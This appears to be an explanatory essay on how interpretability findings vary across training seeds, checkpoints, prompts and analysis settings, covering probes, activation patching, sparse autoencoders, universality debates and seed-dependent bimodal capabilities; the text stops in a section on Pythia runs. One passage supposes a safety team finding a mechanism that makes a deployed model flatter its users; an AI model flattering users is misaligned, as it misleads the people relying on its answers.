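# Reporting variation across model seeds, checkpoints and prompts in interpretability results

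## What can vary behind an interpretability result

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Today it mainly studies language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out. A typical study gives one trained model a set of prompts, applies an analysis tool to its internal states and reports a mechanism. The same researchers might have reported a different mechanism if they had used other prompts or another version of the model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that such papers seldom include any estimate of uncertainty.

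### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A language model starts out as a large collection of random numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of text to improve the model's predictions slightly. Each adjustment is called a step. A training run is the whole process from random weights to finished model, though "run" can also mean the finished model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls this model a "model instance" and identifies it by its architecture (the layout of the network), starting weights and training data.

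A random seed is the number a computer starts from when it generates random numbers with a formula. The same seed gives the same sequence of seemingly random numbers. When a language model is trained, the seed determines its starting weights and the order of the training text. Changing only the seed produces a second model with the same design and text sources but different weights.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, produced such models on purpose. They took Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and trained nine further runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the originals that makes ten runs per size. The seed reaches further into the data here than one might expect. Their software shuffles whole documents before it packs them into training sequences, so two runs do not see the same sequences in a different order;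 the sequences themselves differ.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step of a run. Each Pythia run lasts 143,000 steps and leaves 154 checkpoints: one before training begins, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one at every thousandth step after that. Ten runs with 154 checkpoints each come to 1,540 different sets of weights at a single model size. (Some papers use "checkpoint" more loosely, for any released set of weights, which blurs the difference between another moment of the same run and another run.)

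### What a result looks like

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position.

Suppose a team reports that heads in layer 5 track the subject of the sentence. Tracking the subject would help a model predict English verbs, which must agree with the subject even when another noun stands in between. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives the pair "The book on the table", which takes "is", and "The books on the table", which takes "are". The team could have reached this finding, or a similar one, with a probe, activation patching or a sparse autoencoder.

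A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The team collects layer-5 activations for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and fits a set of weights that predicts the label from the activation. The result is the probe's accuracy on sentences left out of the fitting, say 94%. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that later layers use it. A probe alone would therefore support a weaker claim than the one the team published.

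Activation patching gets at cause and effect by substitution:

1. Run the model on "The book on the table" and record how much more probability it gives to singular verbs than to plural ones. Call this number M.
2. Run it on "The books on the table" and store the activations.
3. Run the singular sentence again, but replace the output of one head in layer 5 with the stored value from the plural sentence, and record M once more.

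The drop in M is that head's score for this pair of sentences. If M falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the head carried much of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. If M stays at 0.60, swapping that head alone makes no difference, perhaps because other heads carry the same information. The team repeats this for many pairs and components, averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring components. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that the team claims produces the behaviour.

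A standard check on such a claim is to hold everything outside the circuit at its plural-sentence activations, switch the input from plural to singular, and measure how much M changes. Wu and colleagues divide this change by the change in the full model to get the circuit's faithfulness. The full model itself would have a faithfulness of 1.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It approximates each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that may hold many thousands. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which keeps the number of active features small. Researchers then name a feature after reading the passages on which it is most active. Our team might find a feature in layer 5 that is active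 on plural subjects. The method is attractive because nobody has to supply a label such as "plural subject" beforehand, but this also means that the list of features depends on the particular training run of the SAE.

### The choices behind one sentence

The published sentence mentions one layer and one grammatical function, but producing the result involved at least six choices, most of which look too minor to report.

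- The seed of the model. The team downloaded one run. Another seed might have put the relevant heads in layer 4, or spread the work over several layers.
- The checkpoint. Most likely the team took the last one. Early in training the heads may not exist yet, and nothing guarantees that a mechanism found halfway through will still be there at the end.
- The sample of prompts. The team used perhaps a thousand sentence pairs out of the countless pairs it could have written. Another thousand of the same kind would give every head a slightly different average score, and a head near the cut-off could drop out of the circuit.
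- The wording of the prompts. "The book on the table" and "The book that the teachers bought" both test agreement, but with different constructions between subject and verb. For a probe, the wording placed around the text can matter as well.
- The seed of the tool. An SAE starts from random weights of its own. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both those weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed that sets the starting weights, and obtained different sets of features from the same model and data.
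- The settings of the analysis. The replacement activation can come from the plural sentence, from an average over many sentences, or be zero. M can measure probabilities or the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The team can combine scores by mean or by median, and has to put the cut-off somewhere.

The settings also include whether patching scores are computed exactly or estimated. The exact method needs separate model runs for every connection and every sentence pair, which quickly takes too much compute. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate adds approximation error to the other sources of variation.

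Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower task, has its own seed, which can also vary.

### Variation in the model and variation in the measurement

The model seed and checkpoint determine which weights the team studies. The remaining choices determine how the team examines those weights, so they can change the result even when the weights stay fixed. Méloux and colleagues describe a circuit as the output of a selection procedure that takes estimated scores and the analyst's settings as inputs, which means the circuit depends on both the model and the pipeline. They vary the pipeline on three released language models without retraining any of them, so the instability they find comes from the measurement.

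The two kinds of variation need different remedies. Testing more prompts makes the estimate of a head's average score more precise, but doesn't show how the score varies across seeds. Retraining with new seeds does show this, but each run's score also includes measurement error, so a poor instrument makes the spread between runs look larger than it is. Van der Wal and colleagues ran into this problem outside interpretability proper, when they tested their Pythia runs for gender bias. The scores varied widely across seeds, and they suspect this was due more to the tests, some of which were short or badly constructed, than to real differences between the models.

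Prompt wording is harder to classify under this scheme. It is a measurement choice, since changing it leaves the model's weights the same. But Wu and colleagues find that prompts built on different templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for the words) tend to activate different circuits in the same model. A circuit that changes with the template can therefore be a correct result for a model that does the task in more than one way. Treating that change as noise and averaging over it would hide these differences.

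### Samples and populations

A sample is the set of cases someone has examined, and the population is the larger set they want to draw a conclusion about. The claims "this model tracks the subject in layer 5" and "models trained this way track the subject in layer 5" have entirely different populations, even though the second sounds like a bolder version of the first. The first claim is about the prompts one model could be given, and the second is about the models that the same training could produce.

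For the claim about this model, the population is every sentence of the relevant kind that anyone could give it, and the team's thousand pairs are a fairly large sample. The claim about models trained this way concerns a population of runs, all those that the same architecture, data and procedure could have produced under other seeds, and the team has sampled only one. Testing ten thousand more sentences would make the claim about the model more precise but would not strengthen the claim about the training procedure.

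Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, put this as a difference between an artifact, meaning the particular model on the researcher's disk, and the procedure that made it. Their case was BERT, a language model from Google on which thousands of papers relied, usually by way of the released weights. They trained 25 new runs with nearly the same recipe. On most tests the original scored within the range of the 25. On one, which asks whether two questions mean the same, it beat all of them, and on a set of reading-comprehension questions it fell behind. Anyone who took the released model as typical would have been right most of the time, with no means of telling when. (Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original recipe exactly, so the seed may not explain the whole of the gap.)

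The claim about runs also needs more careful wording. As Trott notes, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because nothing in training pushes a given function towards head 3 rather than head 7. "Head 3 of layer 5 tracks the subject" can be true of one run, but it is hardly a meaningful hypothesis about the next. Before the team can check its finding against another seed, it has to decide whether a head that tracks the subject would count as the same finding anywhere in layer 5, or anywhere in the middle of the network.

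Papers often make claims about language models in general, a population that includes models with other architectures and training data. Trott objects that nobody has drawn a fair sample from that population, because existing models were built for particular research or commercial purposes.

### Describing a spread

Suppose the team does ten training runs and, for each one, measures what share of the agreement effect disappears when it patches all the heads in layer 5. This gives the team ten numbers between 0 and 1.

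Sellam and colleagues treat the mean result across seeds as an estimate of the average over every seed that might have been drawn, which nobody can observe. The estimate is inexact because both the number of seeds and the number of test examples are finite.

The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically lies from the mean. To calculate it, one sums the squared differences between each score and the mean, divides by nine (one less than the number of runs) and takes the square root. With a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a run at 0.35 is unremarkable, but a run at 0.05 would need explaining. Van der Wal and colleagues measure training stability by the standard deviation across seeds.

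The standard error describes how far the mean is likely to be off. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.10 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.03. Forty runs would halve the standard error, but the standard deviation would stay near 0.10, because adding runs does not make them more alike. A shaded band on a graph can show either quantity. Trott's graph of attention by layer depth has a band of one standard error across seeds, while the graphs of probe scores by van der Wal and colleagues have a band of one standard deviation. With nine or ten runs, a standard deviation band is about three times as wide as a standard error band for the same data.

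What the team counted also matters. A standard error computed over a thousand sentence pairs in one model can be tiny, but it describes only that model.

A distribution is bimodal when its values form two separate clusters. The mean and standard deviation are not enough to show this, because a distribution with a single broad peak can have the same mean and standard deviation. Trott found an example in the smallest Pythia model, where heads that attend to the immediately preceding token tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. An average of 3.5 would not correspond to any layer.

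## Four views of what one result is evidence of

Psychologists distinguish idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Trott applies this distinction to interpretability. A team that has mapped the subject-tracking heads of one model has finished if its aim is idiographic, but if its aim is nomothetic, it still has to work out which parts of the map should hold elsewhere.

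Researchers have viewed a single interpretability result in at least four ways. It can be knowledge about one important model, an example of something that recurs in many models, an estimate with a margin of error, or one point in a comparison between runs. A researcher can hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different experiments.

### One model as the subject

On the case-study view, a widely used language model is worth studying in its own right, because everyone who uses a given release gets answers from the same weights. If a safety team finds a mechanism in those weights that makes the model flatter its users, whether nine other seeds would have developed it makes no difference to those users or to the decision whether to keep the model in service. A single case can also settle some general questions, since one model that plans ahead is enough to refute the claim that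 language models never do.

One example of the practice is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers trained a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and traced how those features influenced one another on one prompt at a time. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". In rhyming couplets, features for a possible final word were active before the second line began in only about half of the poems they examined.

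Lindsey and colleagues call these cases "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it. They don't argue that other models are irrelevant, and at one point they compare Haiku with a smaller, less capable model. Representations that do not depend on the language of the text were more common in Haiku, which they take to suggest a link with capability. This is a nomothetic claim based on two models.

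Even a claim about one model has a sampling problem. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from those successes. This selection doesn't undermine a claim that something exists, but a safety audit often needs to establish that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem using their present methods would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the methods could easily have missed one.

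Trott considers the case-study view as an objection to his own project. He concedes that generalisation is not a concern if interpretability is idiographic. He replies that the field doesn't treat it that way, since researchers name universal circuits as a goal and universality would make their work far more tractable. This seems right as a description of the field, but it gives someone who cares about only one model no reason to generalise.

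A related objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits of any new model quickly, so nobody will need to extrapolate from old ones. Trott answers that a theory of generalisation would still be useful. It would explain what makes two models alike or different, which is scientific progress in itself, and give researchers a vocabulary for the many single-model results that automation would produce. Automated tools also still depend on their prompts and settings, so running one on every model would repeat that source of variation each time.

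### One model as a specimen of many

Studying one model is much more useful if other models contain the same parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper was part of a case study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. Researchers set out to go through the network one neuron at a time, and the journal Distill hosted their short articles in 2020 as a series called *Thread: Circuits*.

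Olah and colleagues start from the widely accepted observation that the first layer of an image network reliably learns Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width. They argue that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for networks to resemble each other only in the first layer. In four different networks, they found neurons that detect curves and others that detect a change from coarse to fine detail. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of images.

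Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to nearly the same pictures while detecting different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. A proper test would check whether the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then whether the same pattern of weights connects them. They thought the hypothesis was probably true but left open whether their few low-level features were typical.

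Olah and colleagues also describe what would follow if universality held or failed. In the best case, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look each one up in every new model. If universality mostly failed, interpretability could continue as a collection of case studies, but researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues also allow for an intermediate case, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others afresh for each model.

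In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that as models improve, their representations (the patterns of activations that encode their inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Trott infers that if the hypothesis is right, larger and better language models might also develop more similar mechanisms.

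Comparing an image model with a language model requires an indirect method, because their activations have different lengths and no common axes. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. If three of the ten match for a photograph of a harbour, that photograph contributes 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share across all images. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%. Huh and colleagues found that the score rises as the language model gets better at predicting text.

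The hypothesis has drawn several replies in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons a larger model can score higher without being more similar to the model it is compared with. Many similarity measures have a chance level that rises with the number of dimensions in the activations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper model has more opportunities to get a high score by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the image-caption pairs many times, recompute the whole score each time, and use a high value from the resulting distribution as the new zero.

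After this correction, agreement on nearest neighbours remained. But the tendency for agreement to increase with model size largely disappeared for global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

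Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the comparison from 1,024 pairs to about a million and finds that the link with language performance weakens. On this account, an overlap of around 1% indicates only partial agreement, even if it is far above chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

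Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the conflict comes from the choice of criterion. Stretching all the distances in a representation unevenly, while keeping their order, leaves every set of neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. Two models can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Their reanalysis also weakens both of the sceptical findings:

- In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers turned a size trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead corrected CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.
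- In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the test becomes finer as the collection grows. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in the settings they tried.

Even if representations did converge, the circuits could still differ, since two networks can encode their inputs similarly and then process them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that similarity between language models is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the answer is fixed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of text. Supporting that conclusion would require scores corrected for chance, because the chance level of CKA may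 differ between trained and untrained networks. But the comparison shows that a CKA of 0.6 should not be read as evidence of shared learning without a baseline.

### When two circuits count as the same

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until its supporters specify which differences they will ignore. If they ignore every difference that a linear map could undo, almost any two representations may match on a small sample. If they require identical distances, representations from models of different widths will generally not match.

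Trott raises the same problem for circuits and borrows his answer from neurophysiology. Nervous systems differ from animal to animal, but researchers still match cells across animals by the genes they express, the timing of their activity and their connections. He proposes five axes along which circuits in two models might correspond. The examples below apply these axes to the subject-tracking heads.

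| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Every run contains heads that track the subject |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth in the network | The heads are in layer 5, or about halfway through |
| Developmental | When in training the components form | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | The heads are one layer after heads that mark nouns |
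| Configurational | Their geometry in the space of weights or activations | The weights of these heads lie in the same region |

A universality claim can be true on one axis and false on another. Trott tested attention heads that attend to the preceding token and found that when these heads form varies much less across Pythia runs than where they form. He anticipates the objection that such heads are too simple, and seeds of one model family too narrow a sample, to show much. He replies that he chose this case because generalisation should be possible there if it is possible anywhere. That is reasonable, but it also means that the result provides little evidence about more complicated circuits.

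Trott grants that function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as the same. The other axes are still informative. If two circuits do the same job but form at different times, the models may differ in other ways too. A match on several axes also gives more reason to believe that the circuits are the same.

The best candidates for universality so far are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Studies have found them at similar relative depths in models of various sizes. They develop in similar ways and always work with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests that induction heads are so consistent partly because they operate directly on tokens and help with next-token prediction, whereas many proposed mechanisms start from a human concept. Trott's second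 reason is that the operation may extend from exact repetitions to more abstract ones, which would make it useful in many contexts. Subject tracking is less closely tied to the training objective, so the team's circuit might not be universal even if induction heads are.

### A result as an estimate

For Méloux and colleagues, a circuit is a statistical estimate, and an estimate needs an uncertainty. Write S(e, x, x′) for the patching score of component e when the model processes prompt x and e takes its activation from prompt x′. The quantity of interest is the average of this score over D, the distribution of all prompt pairs for the behaviour in question:

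μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D

Researchers can only estimate μₑ by averaging over the pairs they have, so components near the cut-off can be included in the circuit with one sample of pairs and excluded with another.

A faithfulness check does not show whether a circuit depends on the prompts sampled, because a second sample might have produced a different circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from resampled data often overlapped only partly, and they ask researchers to report the stability of their circuits routinely, as other sciences report measurement error. The argument applies to the case study as much as to any general theory, since μₑ is a property of a single model.

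An error bar, however, is meaningful only if there is a definite quantity to estimate. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. A circuit is unstable if it changes when the data or settings change, which more data or better approximations might fix. It is non-identifiable if several incompatible circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their experiments measure instability, which non-identifiability would cause but which is not proof of it. They suggest that future methods should perhaps return a probability distribution over circuits instead of one "true" circuit. This would also suit a model that uses different circuits for different sentence patterns.

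Extending the estimate from prompts to training runs takes more than adding seeds to the sample. Head numbers do not correspond across runs, so researchers first have to match the components, for example along one of Trott's axes. Shi and colleagues avoid this step by comparing whole representations. They choose a similarity criterion and call the agreement reliable if the probability that two independently trained models meet it exceeds a chosen level. For two simplified models, they proved how the training procedure and objective affect which criteria are met, but several of the same predictions failed on trained networks that violated the proofs' assumptions.

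### Differences between runs as evidence

Naomi Saphra, then a research fellow at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, complains in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that much research ignores random variation between training runs. She regards that variation as a tool, because if a structure and a behaviour occur together across many random initialisations, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked.

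Suppose the subject-tracking team measures, in each of ten runs, how strongly the heads track the subject and how often the model chooses the right verb when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. If accuracy is higher in the runs where the heads track the subject more strongly, this is evidence that the heads contribute to agreement. A single run could not provide this evidence because it supplies only one pair of numbers. Varying the seed is similar to random assignment in an experiment, but it changes many things about the model at once, so the correlation alone does not establish that the heads cause the higher accuracy.

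Saphra describes meeting this problem in her own work in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which predicted how the models would handle unfamiliar inputs. This suggested that training had led the runs to different solutions, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. The group therefore looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, which supported the idea that runs can get trapped, although some did move to the better cluster.

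This is the core of her argument for studying training. Explanations based only on the finished model risk becoming what she calls just-so stories, pleasing accounts of what a structure is for that ignore how it arose. Like the human tailbone, a structure in a model may be vestigial, useful early in training but not afterwards. For example, researchers improved the performance of image classifiers by preventing them from developing neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, which suggests that the models didn't need those neurons.

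Activation patching tests causes directly, but Saphra gives two reasons to doubt that it settles such cases. Disabling a neuron that interacts strongly with the rest of the network may damage a behaviour in which the neuron has no specific role. Interventions also put the network into states that did not occur in training, where it may behave erratically. Timing can be used as a further check. In one type of language model, performance on difficult points of grammar improved sharply just after a certain internal structure appeared, as one would expect if the structure were responsible.

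In her view, causal claims still need interventions, and even conclusions drawn from training dynamics may need an experiment to confirm them. Some simple claims, such as that a certain neuron is active when a certain property is present, need no training history. In practice, she proposes applying the same analysis to several checkpoints instead of only the last.

The main obstacle is access. Saphra notes that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that it is even rarer to see more than one training run of a large model. Trott argues that a question can be important even when it is hard to investigate, so limited access is not a reason to drop it. Researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2, another openly released family. A study of where heads form also needs only several seeds, not intermediate checkpoints. For most commercial models, though, outside researchers have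 little choice but to study a single finished set of weights.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about aims, which no experiment will resolve. The rest depends on facts about models and methods, such as whether averages across runs are misleading. They may be when the runs fall into distinct clusters, as those of the text classifiers did.

Universality depends on whether mechanisms recur when only the seed changes, which is an easier condition to meet than recurrence across architectures or between images and text. If subject-tracking heads appear in one run and not in the next, researchers have little reason to expect them in a different model family. Saphra's approach relies on such differences, but they have to be real, so researchers need to know how much of the variation comes from the method.

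It is also unclear what researchers gain from access to a model's internals. Case studies are appealing because researchers can examine a mechanism directly in the one model they care about, without inferring it from the average behaviour of a group. But a patching score is normally an average over many prompts, and a probe is fitted to many texts at once, so a study of one model may still have the problems of averaging on a smaller scale.

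## What an average over training runs can hide

Suppose the subject-tracking team fits the same probe to ten runs that differ only in seed. It puts the scores on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors. Eight runs score 0.90 and two score 0.30. The mean is 0.78, the standard deviation 0.25 and the standard error 0.08. The team could report these ten numbers in several accurate ways.

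| Summary | Value | What a reader is likely to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard error | 0.78 ± 0.08 | Ten runs that all do fairly well |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.78 ± 0.25 | Runs scattered widely around 0.78 |
| Median and interquartile range | 0.90 (0.90 to 0.90) | Ten runs in perfect agreement |
| A dot for every run | Eight dots at 0.90, two at 0.30 | Two kinds of run |

No run scores within 0.1 of the mean, 0.78. The small standard error looks reassuring, but it measures only how precisely the mean is estimated. The standard deviation, 0.25, hints at the problem because adding it to the mean gives a number above the highest possible score, though few readers will do that sum. The median accurately describes the typical run. The interquartile range covers only the middle half of the runs, so it doesn't reflect two bad runs in ten.

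The plot is the only one of the four that would prompt the team to ask what went wrong in two runs. It also helps explain why a mean changed. If a new training recipe raises the mean from 0.78 to 0.84, every run may have improved by 0.06, which would mean the recipe makes the representation slightly clearer. Or one of the two low runs may have joined the high group while the other nine stayed where they were, which would mean the recipe makes a run more likely to form the representation at all.

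### Fine-tuned models that learned different rules

The best-known early example of such a spread comes from BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained copy 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT changed between runs. On new pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the pairs.

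The researchers then tested the 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share their words will predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps of this kind, the models scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. On a related type, with a prepositional phrase after the subject, they scored from 4% to 76%.

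McCoy and colleagues published the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation for all thirty types of sentence, and histograms for the most variable ones. On the swaps, mean accuracy was 19% and the standard deviation was 17 points, but the same procedure occasionally produced a model that got two thirds of them right. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that BERT fine-tuned this way can't tell subject from object. The maximum gives that reader a reason to ask what makes BERT learn one rule rather than another, instead of what it can learn.

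Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found structure in this spread by averaging the weights of two of the 100 runs in varying proportions and measuring how each blend performed on ordinary MNLI pairs. Within some groups of runs, the blends worked about as well as the originals. Between groups, blends near an even mix had a higher loss (the error that training minimises) than either original. This barrier separated the runs into two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one behaved as if word order didn't matter.

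Juneja and colleagues found the clusters from the loss on ordinary MNLI data, without using HANS, and cluster membership then predicted the HANS scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) treats sorting the runs by HANS score and sorting them by cluster as essentially equivalent. But in Juneja and colleagues' results, runs near the edge of the better cluster behaved a little like runs in the other, so two clusters on the loss surface need not appear as two clearly separate peaks in a histogram of scores.

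The same study also found clusters on two other tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The checkpoint comparison that Saphra described in The Gradient came from the question task. But all of these runs started from the same pretrained model. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too, but they did not test this.

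### Capabilities that some seeds learn and others don't

Most benchmark scores improve smoothly as language models get larger, but a few jump suddenly. One explanation is that a capability becomes available only above a certain size. Sceptics reply that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partial progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation, that at many sizes a model may learn the skill or fail to, depending on the seed, and that size changes the probability of success.

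Testing this takes far more runs than researchers usually train, so the team began with small transformers and two artificial tasks. In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to produce sequences of 60. At each model size, the team trained 200 seeds on addition and 250 on counting, all from scratch.

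At many model sizes, accuracy on longer addition problems was bimodal across seeds, with one group near the bottom of the scale and another well above it. The smallest models all failed. Once models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer, a successful group appeared abruptly, at sizes well below those where most seeds succeeded.

The mean and the mode (the most common result) can give very different pictures of how performance grows with model size. Suppose failed runs score about 0, successful runs score about 0.9, and moving to the next model size raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%. The mean rises from 0.36 to 0.54, but the mode jumps from 0 to 0.9 because most runs now succeed. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in the addition task. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually with size, except between two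 and three layers, while the mode jumped.

A researcher who trains one model at each size draws one run from each of these distributions. The resulting curve jumps wherever the draw moves from the low group to the high one. The team found that, with the same data and settings, some seeds gave curves that rose almost in a straight line and others gave curves with a sudden breakthrough. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't prevent this, because the starting weights it produces for a small model have no meaningful relation to those for a larger one.

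In the counting task, the proportion of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered as the models became wider, while accuracy among the runs that reached at least 50% rose steadily. Mean accuracy over all runs also fell and then recovered, which misleadingly made it look as though extra capacity did harm for a while.

To answer the sceptics, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure. For each addition problem they took the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, then averaged over problems. This measure reflects small improvements, but the runs still formed two groups.

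Zhao and colleagues also studied larger models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They took the released models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and then trained all the weights further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model. Every run of a given model therefore started with mostly the same weights, which makes the experiment closer to fine-tuning than to retraining from scratch with different seeds.

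When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, they split into two groups, one still near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Once the MMLU share rose above 20%, every run scored roughly 25% or better. The larger model had already reached that level at a 10% share. Much of the split therefore comes from whether a run relearned how to give an answer, and less of it from knowledge of the subject matter.

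For the 10% mixture, the team applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss to check for the two groups. The test uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of runs at or below each value. It finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve is closest to the observed one, and the dip is the largest gap between the two curves. A dip that is large compared with those usually found in same-size samples from a single-peaked distribution is evidence of more than one peak. Here the p-value was below 0.001. The test doesn't show how many groups there are or how big they are, and it needs many runs. The ten probe scores at the start of this section have a dip of 0.10, which is unremarkable for a sample of ten.

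A third experiment comes closest to ordinary language-model training, though on a small scale. The team trained models of three to six layers from scratch on artificial English sentences, including examples of turning statements into questions. These examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. Test sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" separate the rules, since only the second gives a grammatical question. With one data mixture and 80 seeds, the three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their mean would match that of the three-layer models, though none of them would behave like a three-layer model.

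All of these experiments measure what models can do. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the activations or circuits of their runs, so their results don't show that mechanisms are bimodal. Two runs that both reach 100% may do so in different ways, and a run that fails may contain most of the mechanism a successful run uses. But a team that averages an internal measurement over runs like these would mix models that have the skill with models that lack it, so it should at least sort them by behaviour first.

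### Fifty Pythia runs, two of them unstable

Training runs are likely to split into distinct groups on artificial tasks chosen for their sudden jumps. The PolyPythias give a better idea of ordinary pretraining because they are general language models, each trained from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude from all fifty runs that training is largely stable. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks across seeds, and generally improved at the same stages of training.

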